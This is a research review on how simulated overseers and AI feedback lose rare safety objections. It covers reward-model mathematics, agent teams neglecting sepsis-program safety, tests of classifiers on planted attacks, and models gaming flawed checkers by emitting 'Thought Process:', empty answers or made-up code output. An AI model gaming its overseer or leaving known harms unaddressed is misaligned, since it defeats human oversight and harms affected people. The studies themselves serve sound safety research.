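Opinions that few people share also fare worse in summaries, but the average difference is small. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries from 18 models. The researchers collected 1,000 written opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A model trained on human ratings then scored how well the summaries represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

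Every model's summaries represented self-described minority views less well than other views. The gap reached 0.08 for tariffs and was about 0.02 for the question about AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs encourage useful conversations about race. The average gaps for these were 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked opinions at random, the gap was 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the larger gaps.

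Fewer than one in ten opinions belonged to both kinds of minority. People often don't realise they are saying something unusual, and those who feel alone in their view may be saying something common. A system that protects only dissenters who identify themselves would miss many rare observations. The scores also can't show how often an opinion vanished entirely, which matters more for a critical objection than a small loss of average coverage.

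### When no agent is responsible for safety

An agent in a team can notice a danger and say nothing because the problem is outside its task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues found in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent built on the same model. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why.

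In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program.

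With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When agents built a system to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

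Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to others when others could also act. A model read the agents' records and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often. Across all five models, single agents' programs scored 24.1 points higher than teams' programs. After a statistical adjustment for the three behaviours, the difference was 3.9 points:

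(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84 percent

This suggests that the behaviours account for most of the gap, but it doesn't prove that they caused it. The model that labelled the records also had access to each program's score, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to quote evidence. The same behaviours explained the gap much less clearly for the news task.

Adding more reviewers did not reliably solve the problem, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Results were better when the manager named one agent as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it. In the sepsis task, this raised the safety score by 26.4 points over an ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised it by 31.8 points.

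The safety lead mainly made the team more likely to test the program and fix the problems it found. The document hardly affected testing, but seems to have made the programmers' decisions more cautious. Because the two goals conflicted, greater safety also meant treating more patients at a higher cost. The study used only Claude models.

### Assigned and genuine dissent

A developer could guarantee dissent by having one model play devil's advocate and argue against whatever the rest of the panel prefers. Psychologists have tested whether this works among people. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) contains an extract from a book by Charlan Nemeth that describes an experiment in which each participant favoured low compensation in a case and learned that two others agreed. In some groups, another person argued for high compensation, making the same arguments whether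 they really held this view or were playing devil's advocate at the experimenter's request.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) cites an earlier comparison of devil's advocates and genuine dissenters, in which people facing a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. The paper's own experiment counted and rated the solutions that people proposed. Groups with a genuine dissenter did better than groups with a devil's advocate, whether the advocate's real opinion was unknown, matched the assigned argument or contradicted it.

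Other experiments also suggest that genuine disagreement works better than a devil's advocate, but that the advocate has some value. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) found that real differences of opinion did more than an assigned advocate to stop groups from seeking only evidence that supported their preference. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2008) found that groups were less inclined to put more money into a failing choice when they had both real disagreement and an assigned advocate.

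A genuine dissenter can help a group even when wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. No member had enough information to identify the best one alone. Disagreement led members to share what they knew, so groups that initially disagreed chose better than groups that agreed on a wrong candidate, even when nobody had initially favored the best one.

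It is uncertain whether these findings carry over to models. Models can at least play a critic fairly well. *When Roles Fail* (2026) gave models opposing roles in analysing political statements, and found that they kept to a critical role more reliably than to a charitable one. But a second copy of the same model told to disagree may still lack the knowledge or attention to find the real problem.

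An assigned objection is also weaker evidence than a spontaneous one. In the earlier example with five raters, one spontaneous objection raised the estimated chance of harm from 1 percent to 3.8 percent, but an objection from a devil's advocate that objects to everything would leave it at 1 percent. Someone has to check the advocate's reasons, because only they can distinguish this case from the others. A chair that knows the advocate always objects may dismiss it even on the rare occasion when it is right.

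## What lost objections do to a model trained on AI feedback

When a simulated overseer's verdicts become training data, an objection it misses can change how the trained model behaves in later conversations. An objection can influence that model only if it survives labelling, the merging of several people's labels, the reward model and the final stage of training. Human feedback already loses objections along the way, so the baseline for AI feedback should be what human feedback actually preserves.

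### Majority labels and their alternatives

Muhumuza and colleagues traced this loss in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that they also checked for signs of careless labelling. They trained three versions of a small language model to classify the posts. The first learned only the majority label. The second learned soft labels, which record how the annotators' votes were split, so two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become 67 and 33 percent. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged these outputs to classify each post.

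| Training labels | Accuracy when annotators agreed | Accuracy when annotators disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about hateful versus offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 71% |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 65% |
| Separate output for each annotator | 83% | 55% | 50% |

The researchers counted about 70 percent of predictions on disputed posts as matching the majority and about 30 percent as matching a dissenting annotator. But the accuracy figures suggest that closer to 58 percent matched the majority and that some matched no annotator.

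Neither alternative fixed the problem, partly because both still ended with a single label. A perfect soft-label classifier would put 67 percent on hate speech and 33 percent on offensive, so its top answer would still be the majority's. Averaging 106 outputs likewise lets the majority outweigh the dissenting ones. The separate outputs did make the classifier less confident when it was wrong, so a developer could send low-confidence posts to a person.

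Oesterling and colleagues found that a majority vote discards some groups' safety objections, and they also examined what those objections were. They used people's ratings of conversations to learn a list of rules for each demographic group and another for the overall majority. Each rule is a set of features that together make a conversation unsafe. Groups differed from one another; for example, college-educated raters objected to a reply that suggested tea for a cough, which could be read as medical advice, while raters with a high school education or less considered it safe.

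A developer can restore these objections by adding a group's rules to the majority's list. The rules can only mark conversations as unsafe, never clear them, so the longer list keeps every objection the majority would raise. It also produces more false alarms if some of the group's rules reflect mistakes.

Keeping disagreement can also improve a chatbot. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated replies to prompts about gender. About three people rated each reply on a five-point scale, and they disagreed about 85 percent of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven models on each version using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

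| How the researchers combined the ratings | Average reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | 0.229 |
| Took the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking the majority rating. Averaging also leaves one number per reply, but it did almost as well as keeping every rating because one severe rating out of three changes an average but not a majority vote. Using only unanimous ratings did worst, but it also gave the models far less data to learn from. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' replies, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85 percent of the time.

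Some of the disagreement that these methods preserve is noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Much of the rest is not about harm. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in preference data to causes such as vague requests and response style. Critical objections are therefore likely to be only a small share of the minority labels that a vote discards.

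### Ninety-five mild preferences and five severe objections

Even if a developer keeps every vote, a reward model can lose how strongly people feel. Suppose 100 people compare two answers, A and B. For 95 of them, A is slightly better, by 1 point. The other five find A disastrous, 100 points worse than B. On average, A is worse by about 4 points:

(95 × 1 + 5 × (−100)) / 100 = −4.05

The data contain only 95 votes for A and 5 for B. The Bradley–Terry model chooses the score gap d that makes these votes most likely. If σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the predicted chance that a person prefers A, the best d maximises:

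95 log σ(d) + 5 log(1 − σ(d))

The maximum is at σ(d) = 0.95, which gives:

d = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.9

The reward model therefore puts A well ahead. It would give A the same lead if the five people preferred B by only 1 point, and then A really would be better on average, by 0.9 points.

Because of this lead, training with a KL penalty of strength 1 multiplies the odds that the model gives A by 19. A model that gave each answer half the time before training then gives A 95 percent of the time. With a penalty half as strong, it gives A 99.7 percent of the time.

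The example assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer. If the 95 instead chose with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry formula gives for a difference of 1 point, each would choose A only 73 percent of the time. A, the disastrous answer, would then get about 69 percent of all votes and still lead by 0.8 points.

Comparisons also don't record how serious an objection is when everyone shares it. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, contrast an answer that fixes a spelling mistake with one that corrects dangerous medical advice. Almost everyone prefers the better answer in both cases, so the reward model scores the two improvements as equally large. Training still improves the model on either prompt considered alone. But improving a model on some prompts can make it worse on others, and the data don't show that the medical prompt matters more. In one training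 run, the model ended up worse than it started on 27 percent of the comparisons the researchers tracked.

Whitfill and Slocum proved that no training method that uses only comparisons can always find the best model. They propose asking people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, and labellers said that each pair took 6 to 10 percent longer than a plain comparison. A reward model fitted to the average amount would score B higher in the example above, because the five severe objections would outweigh the 95 mild preferences.

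### Reward models and the Borda count

The reward model follows the majority when there are only two answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that with more answers it follows a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each answer by its average share of votes against the others. Their theorem covers data affected by hidden context, meaning anything that influences people's choices but is not in the reward model's input, such as who is rating.

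At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each answer as it has in the data. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more wins in the data.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a fixed set of answers, and a reward model that can assign any score to any answer. It also assumes a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees a single solution. Real reward models are trained on limited data and must score answers outside that data, so they follow the Borda count only approximately.

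Under the Borda count, a small minority can sometimes win. Suppose the data also include 19 poor answers that everyone ranks below B. The 95 people put A first, while the five put it last, below even the poor answers. A then gets 95 percent of the votes against every rival. B gets 5 percent against A and 100 percent against each poor answer:

(0.05 + 19) / 20 = 95.25 percent

The reward model now slightly prefers B, because the five people could show how bad they thought A was by ranking it below so many other answers. With 18 poor answers, A and B would tie, and with fewer, A would win. Whether a minority objection changes the result may therefore depend on which other answers the developer happened to include.

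Siththaranjan and colleagues also showed that the Borda count gives the same ranking as average value if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. A critical minority objection violates this condition, because opinions of A are extremely lopsided and opinions of B are not. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on users' comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and greatly harms those who need the money.

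Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad such losses can get. They took the average value people would get from the best possible model and divided it by the average value they get from the trained model. Let b measure how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. For large b, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a ratio much below b/2. In the worst case, RLHF's ratio is at least about b, and it can grow exponentially with b when training must also keep the model close to its original state. Typical losses may be far smaller than these worst cases.

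A reward model can also record disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to estimate a range of values for each answer, using comparisons that mixed two goals, helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25 percent of the time. Scoring each reply by the low end of its estimated range reduced this to 13 percent, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes another approach, fitting several reward models whose combined choices match the split among raters.

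### Replacing the raters with one AI labeller

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that, with RLAIF, the trained model's preferences no longer trace back to a sample of people.

A single AI labeller can erase all evidence of an objection. In 10,000 human comparisons like the one between A and B, about 500 labels would favour B. A would still win, but its lead would be smaller and the labels would show that someone objected. An AI labeller that picks A every time leaves no such evidence. If it instead recorded a 95 percent preference for A, the reward model would learn the same gap between the answers as it would from the human labels.

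An AI labeller's judgements may also match some groups' better than others'. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* tested 23 open models on rating texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. When the models were given no demographic profile, their ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Telling instruction-tuned models to judge as a member of a minority group tended to move their ratings further from that group's real ones, especially for offensiveness. A developer therefore cannot count on a persona to restore a group's missing objections.

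An average can hide this kind of mismatch. *AltRA-Test* (2026) tested how well AI judges could replace human annotators in rating conversations for safety. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only for Latinx annotators. All the failures were narrow, so they show a small mismatch rather than a complete loss of any group's views.

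An AI labeller's main advantage is that a developer can specify what it should look for. If a written principle says to reject any answer with the feature that the five people found disastrous, and the labeller recognises that feature, it chooses B in all 100 comparisons. The objection of those five people then determines every label. Human raters can also follow written rules, but a model can relabel an entire dataset cheaply whenever the rules change.

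How a developer applies the principles also matters. Constitutional AI drew one of 16 principles at random for each comparison. If only one principle led the labeller to choose B, B would win one comparison in 16 and A would lead by ln 15, or about 2.7. That is almost the same as A's lead in the human vote of 95 to five, so the objection would be lost in the same way. A principle against a critical harm should therefore apply to every comparison.

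Written principles also depend on the labeller recognising the harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI judges agreed less about safety and cultural sensitivity than about more clear-cut criteria, and suggests they may be better at spotting obvious signs of danger than at judging harms that depend on context. A labeller applying a principle could reliably catch a poison mentioned by name but miss a remark that is threatening only to someone who knows its history.

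Cheap labels also help with rare cases because they make a larger training set affordable, and a labeller can object only to cases in that set. If a dangerous kind of request occurs once in 100,000 prompts, a random set of 20,000 prompts has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one. A set of 200,000 has an 86 percent chance. If AI labels cost a tenth as much as human ones, labelling the larger set with AI costs the same as labelling the smaller set with humans.

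### When training reinforces a fault

A missed objection does the most damage when the fault itself earns extra reward. An invented detail, for example, can make an answer look more complete. Let g be the extra reward that the fault earns, L the penalty when the overseer catches it, and s the overseer's sensitivity. (L is now a number in the training reward, not the real loss from the harm.) On average, the fault changes the reward by:

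g − s × L

Training makes answers with a higher average reward more common, so the fault spreads when:

s < g / L

Here, an answer keeps the gain g even when the overseer catches the fault, and the penalty is subtracted from that gain. If catching the fault also cancels the gain, the threshold is g / (g + L), which is almost the same when L is much larger than g.

Scores with a fixed range limit the penalty. For example, a judge scoring answers from 1 to 10 might give a plain answer 6, and a faulty one 9 if the judge misses the fault or 1 if the judge catches it. Then g is 3, L is 8, and the threshold is 37.5 percent. Most of the lenient judges in the study of programming feedback caught fewer than 25 percent of invalid comments. If the judge caught 25 percent of faults, the faulty answer would average 7 points, so training would favour it over the plain one. Because no score is lower than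 1, the judge also can't penalise a disastrous fault more than a lesser one that already gets 1.

With a penalty of 1,000 points, the threshold falls to 0.3 percent. Even an overseer that rarely catches the fault could then stop it from spreading, but no penalty is large enough if the overseer never catches it.

Large penalties make false alarms expensive too. If the overseer wrongly objects to a share a of plain answers, the fault spreads when:

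s − a < g / L

A false alarm rate of 1 percent would lower the average score of plain answers by 10 points, from 6 to −4. If a refusal earned 2 points and never led to a penalty, the model would learn to refuse. A developer trying to prevent one rare harm could therefore make the model useless on a whole subject.

Some training methods also weaken large penalties. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a model gives several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A huge penalty increases the standard deviation, which limits the penalty's effect. When the overseer catches nothing, the division magnifies the fault's small gain. If half the answers in a group of eight are faulty, and a fault gains 3 points when missed and loses 1,000 when caught, the overseer must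 catch about 25 percent of faults for training to discourage them. Without the division, the threshold is 0.3 percent. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out this division.

### Random misses and repeated misses

When a fault earns nothing extra, g is zero, and the fault spreads only if the overseer's sensitivity is below its false alarm rate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derived this condition for GRPO in *Rate or Fate?* and tested it by training a small model to write programs while deliberately corrupting the scores. Accuracy rose when the checker rejected wrong programs more often than correct ones and fell when it rejected them less often. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the best score fell only from 0.892 to 0.878 when the share of wrong programs that passed was raised from 5 to 50 percent.

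These results suggest that training can tolerate many missed objections, but the errors in both experiments were random. An AI labeller may miss the same kind of fault every time, and a model trained on its labels can learn to produce those faults. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and repeated errors by training two small models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could build specific flaws into the checker and measure the effects exactly.

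In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, a model trained with a correct checker reached a final accuracy of 85.6 percent. When the checker missed wrong answers at random, training took longer but reached a similar accuracy. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving early and ended at 64.3 percent. When it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6 percent, and the model began to write what looked like program code and make up the output.

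The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers close to the correct one. Accepting only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, did more damage than accepting both, although fewer errors got through.

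False alarms were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every correct answer in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both still learned to do the sums. This gives developers another reason to prefer an overseer that objects too often, at least when the model has an acceptable way to avoid the false alarms.

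A model does not always learn to exploit an overseer's repeated misses. When the flaw rewarded a phrase that was initially rare and usually accompanied wrong answers, the phrase tended to become rarer because correct answers earned more reward. Gupta and Joshi also report that the model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. A rare fault is therefore most dangerous when the model can find it easily and the overseer consistently misses it.

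Models can learn to exploit flaws in real AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. By the end of training, 94 percent of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, training against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, mostly because the model learned to submit empty answers.

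An overseer's sensitivity can also fall as the model improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a stronger model's. Training can move a model toward the errors its overseer misses. In an earlier example, the Road Runner program found a way to die that its Blocker did not recognise. Sensitivity that is above g/L at the start of training may therefore fall below it by the end.

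When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one training step in ten, it largely repaired the cases where accuracy had stopped improving, but preventing the collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. A developer who mixes some human labels into AI feedback may need many more of them when training strongly rewards the fault.

### AI feedback and human feedback compared

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure the loss of rare objections directly. Researchers would have to train matching models, one on human feedback and one on AI feedback, and count how often each does something that a person had objected to. Existing comparisons measure average quality, and most studies of minority preferences use only human labels.

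*RLTHF* (2025) compares models trained on human labels with models trained on GPT-4o's labels. On a dataset of helpful and harmless conversation, the human-trained model had a win rate of 55.7 percent and the AI-trained model 49.2 percent. On summaries, the win rates were 60.2 and 59.2 percent. The paper's own method, which sends a selected 6 to 7 percent of the examples to people and uses AI labels for the rest, beat both. These results slightly favour human labels over AI labels, whereas the earlier comparison by Lee and colleagues found that AI feedback produced more harmless responses.

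Ali and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of raters changes the trained model. They trained separate models on women's and men's toxicity ratings of replies from the same set. The models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. This difference was small compared with the 0.242 reduction from training on everyone's ratings, but it was statistically significant across the seven models.

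The effect was also limited to what the raters had judged. Training on women's toxicity ratings did not significantly change the models' emotional awareness, which was measured separately. If AI feedback behaves the same way, restoring lost objections on one subject may not restore those on another.

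## How to test for lost objections and keep them

Because critical cases are rare, a simulated overseer can agree with a human overseer almost all of the time and still miss every critical objection. A valid test must therefore measure sensitivity on critical cases alone, and measure false alarms separately on acceptable cases.

### The rule of three

Even a stand-in that catches every critical case in a test may miss some in use. If its true miss rate is π, the chance that it misses none of n independent cases is (1 − π)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the miss rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the approximation, known as the rule of three:

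upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no misses in 300 critical cases, the miss rate is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The bound rises quickly with each miss.

| Misses in 300 critical cases | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 5.6% |

If one case in 1,000 is critical, a developer would need about 300,000 natural cases to collect 300 critical ones. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 800 hours to review them all. If that person overlooked the same dangers as the stand-in, the test would not count them as misses. Developers therefore plant dangerous cases whose correct verdict they already know.

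The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent, but planted cases often come in families. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks for coding agents from only 13 software projects, by varying the harm and how well the code hid it. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of each of 30 incidents, and the stand-in's errors on versions of the same incident have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for the effective number of votes in a panel then gives the effective number of cases:

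300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

With no misses, the upper bound is about 5.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

### What planted cases leave out

Planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones. In Anthropic's test, auto mode's classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions but only 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The two sets contain different dangers, so planting may not explain the whole difference. The real set also could not include dangers that nobody noticed, because Anthropic took it from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

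Other planted cases are harder than real ones. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions to find weaknesses in auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent, but Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic. Apollo also kept some attacks secret until the final test. The new classifier caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those that the old one had caught. Without secret cases, a developer can't tell whether a reviewer has become better at recognising danger or has only learned the known examples.

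A reviewer can also score well by refusing everything that looks like a planted case. To detect this, Wu and colleagues gave each dangerous task a safe twin with the same request and the same command. The two versions differ only in the code the command runs, which in the dangerous version deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Blocking the safe version is always a false alarm. Reviewers that judged only the text tended to block both versions.

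The share of dangerous actions planted in a test also affects human overseers, because people searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can raise miss rates from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent, mainly because people become less willing to report a target. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same pattern as novices. A test in which half of the actions are dangerous would therefore overstate how often people catch dangerous actions at work, where such actions are rarer.

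Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in one ordinary trial in ten. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, at least half of which contained a T. False alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two possible targets, the added trials mainly improved detection of the target they showed more often. Airports already project images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to train and monitor screeners. An employer could similarly plant dangerous commands to keep human overseers alert, but this would probably help most with dangers that resemble the planted ones.

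### Counting who alone objected

A paired design, in which a person and a simulated overseer judge the same cases, shows how many of the person's objections would be lost if the simulated overseer took over. Comparing their overall rates does not show this. Suppose the person stops 90 percent of 300 dangerous actions and the simulated overseer stops 93 percent. The simulated overseer misses 21 actions, but the person may have stopped all of those or none.

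| | Stand-in objected | Stand-in approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person objected | 267 | 3 | 270 |
| Person approved | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 279 | 21 | 300 |

In this invented example, replacing the person with the stand-in loses three objections and gains twelve. If their errors had been independent, with the same overall rates, the replacement would have lost about 19 and gained about 28. The 1,053-tester study of auto mode used a paired design, so Anthropic could report that the testers alone had stopped six commands.

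Pairing also makes the comparison more precise. If the person and the stand-in had judged separate sets of 300 cases, the margin of error on their 3-point difference would have been about 4.5 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With the paired results above, the margin is about 2.5 points, because cases that both caught or both missed don't add noise.

A developer can read the three lost cases and see what they have in common. Three missed deletions of backups would matter much more than three missed deletions of temporary files.

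### A test that rewards agreement

Developers who replace annotators often want a single pass or fail. *AltRA-Test* proposes a statistical test for this. It takes three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares agreement before and after. Let R_h be the agreement among people and R_m the agreement after the replacement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model passes if repeated resampling of the items shows, with 95 percent confidence, that:

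R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h) > 0

The last term lets the model increase disagreement by up to 10 percent. For example, if human agreement is 0.2, disagreement can rise from 0.8 to 0.88, which lowers agreement to 0.12.

The test works well when every item has one correct label. In simulations with 200 items, it passed 98 percent of the models that were more accurate than the people and fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. On a set of images with known labels, eight of the nine model setups that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

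The results changed when the simulated annotators belonged to two groups with different views. A model that followed the larger group usually passed, sometimes even when it made somewhat more errors than people. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even when it made fewer errors than people.

A single contested remark shows why. Suppose one rater in ten objects to it. Two randomly chosen raters agree with probability:

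0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent

A model that always approves the remark agrees with a random rater 90 percent of the time, while one that always objects agrees 10 percent of the time. By this measure, the model that erases the objection is a better annotator than a real person, so a model can pass by conforming to the majority. With real data, 49 of the 71 passes in the main experiment came from models that raised agreement. Those models may have made fewer mistakes than people or removed real differences of opinion, and a pass doesn't show which.

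The researchers designed the test to preserve what annotators share, and they suggest two variants for preserving disagreement. One runs the test separately within each group, as in the earlier results for 13 demographic groups. This requires at least three labels from every group on each item, and a model becomes less likely to pass every test as the number of groups grows. The other also fails models that raise agreement too much, but it needs far more data. With 300 items, it passed only 52 percent of simulated models that were exactly as accurate as people.

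Neither variant gives extra weight to rare cases. About 100 items are often enough for a model to pass the standard test, but if one case in 1,000 is critical, a random set of 100 has a 90 percent chance of containing none.

### Asking for a distribution, or for a jury

The easiest way to keep minority objections is to ask a model what share of people would object, and to send the case to a person when that share exceeds a threshold. Ni and colleagues found that asking for the share was more accurate on contested cases than collecting separate verdicts.

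Keeping rare objections also produces more false alarms. Suppose 100 actions in 10,000 would each draw objections from 10 percent of people. The model correctly estimates 10 percent for all of them, but it gives the same estimate for one in twenty of the other actions, to which nobody would object. A person would have to read 595 actions to find the 100. Checking the model's estimates also takes many raters, because even a group of 20 may include nobody who shares a 10 percent objection.

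Another approach is to model individual annotators and choose whose judgments count. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) introduced this as jury learning. Their system learns from the labels of every annotator in a dataset. A developer specifies the make-up of a jury, such as how many seats go to women or to Black annotators, and the system fills the seats with modelled annotators and combines their predicted verdicts. When content moderators chose their own juries, 14 percent of the classifications changed.

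Reserved seats may not be enough if the jury decides by majority. In the earlier example of a slur, four in five members of the targeted group object, and nobody else does. If the group has six of twelve seats, the jury cannot reach the seven objections needed for a majority. With nine seats, it has about a 74 percent chance of reaching seven. Under a minority veto that lets any three jurors block a remark, six seats give a 98 percent chance of blocking the slur. But three jurors could then also block a harmless remark.

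Jury learning makes explicit whose objections count, but someone still has to decide that. It also needs many labels from each kind of annotator. Because the modelled jurors imitate real annotators, they may not object to a kind of harm that those annotators never saw.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

A stand-in can decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. This works only for cases that the stand-in recognises as doubtful.

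Even an accurate estimate of risk may not show where a second opinion would help. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied agents doing simulated household tasks. From the same point in each task, it compared letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 70 percent, handing over was best in 46 percent of cases and quitting in 48 percent. The risk score could not distinguish between these two groups of cases. Adjusting a confidence score to match the real failure rate almost perfectly did not improve the decisions based on it.

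The researchers then trained the same kind of predictor to estimate how well a handover would turn out instead of how likely the agent was to fail. The average loss compared with the best possible choices fell from 0.51 to 0.09. In a further test on 300 new tasks, a stronger model took over instead of the expert program. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35 percent of the time and succeeded on 45 percent of tasks, while one based on failure risk handed over 48 percent of the time and succeeded on 37 percent. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. The method also requires tasks that researchers can replay from the same point, which is difficult when a task changes a company's live systems.

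People who review the doubtful cases can also miss dangerous actions. Suppose a developer sent them every action that auto mode's quick first check flags but its second check would release. At the error rates Anthropic reported, if one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the reviewers would see about 800 harmless actions for every dangerous one. That ratio encourages approval fatigue and makes people more likely to miss the rare dangerous action. The developer would have to narrow the queue, for example to actions that the system cannot undo.

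### Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

If a developer needs to know how often people would object, and not which cases they would stop, a small human sample can correct a simulation. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this on questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court. The method simulates answers for a large group of N people, and collects both real and simulated answers for n others:

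estimate = λ × (average of the N simulated answers) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) over the n people

The weight λ runs from 0, which ignores the simulation, to 1, which uses it fully. Suppose 2 percent of a large simulated group object. Among 100 other people, 10 really object, but only 2 of their simulated counterparts do. With λ equal to 1, the estimate is:

2% + (10% − 2%) = 10%

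Four ways of simulating respondents produced estimated averages with average errors of 35 to 86 percent. Correcting the estimates with 100 human responses reduced those errors to 2.8 to 5.4 percent when the researchers chose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible.

Most of the information came from the people. The chosen weights averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, depending on the question. With the best method, adding the simulation made 100 human answers about as informative as 107, and as 114 on that method's best question. Krsteski and colleagues warn that correcting with a sparse or unrepresentative sample can shift answers toward majority patterns and leave minority answers wrong. On the diet survey, the correction reduced the error for six of the seven subgroups reported but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

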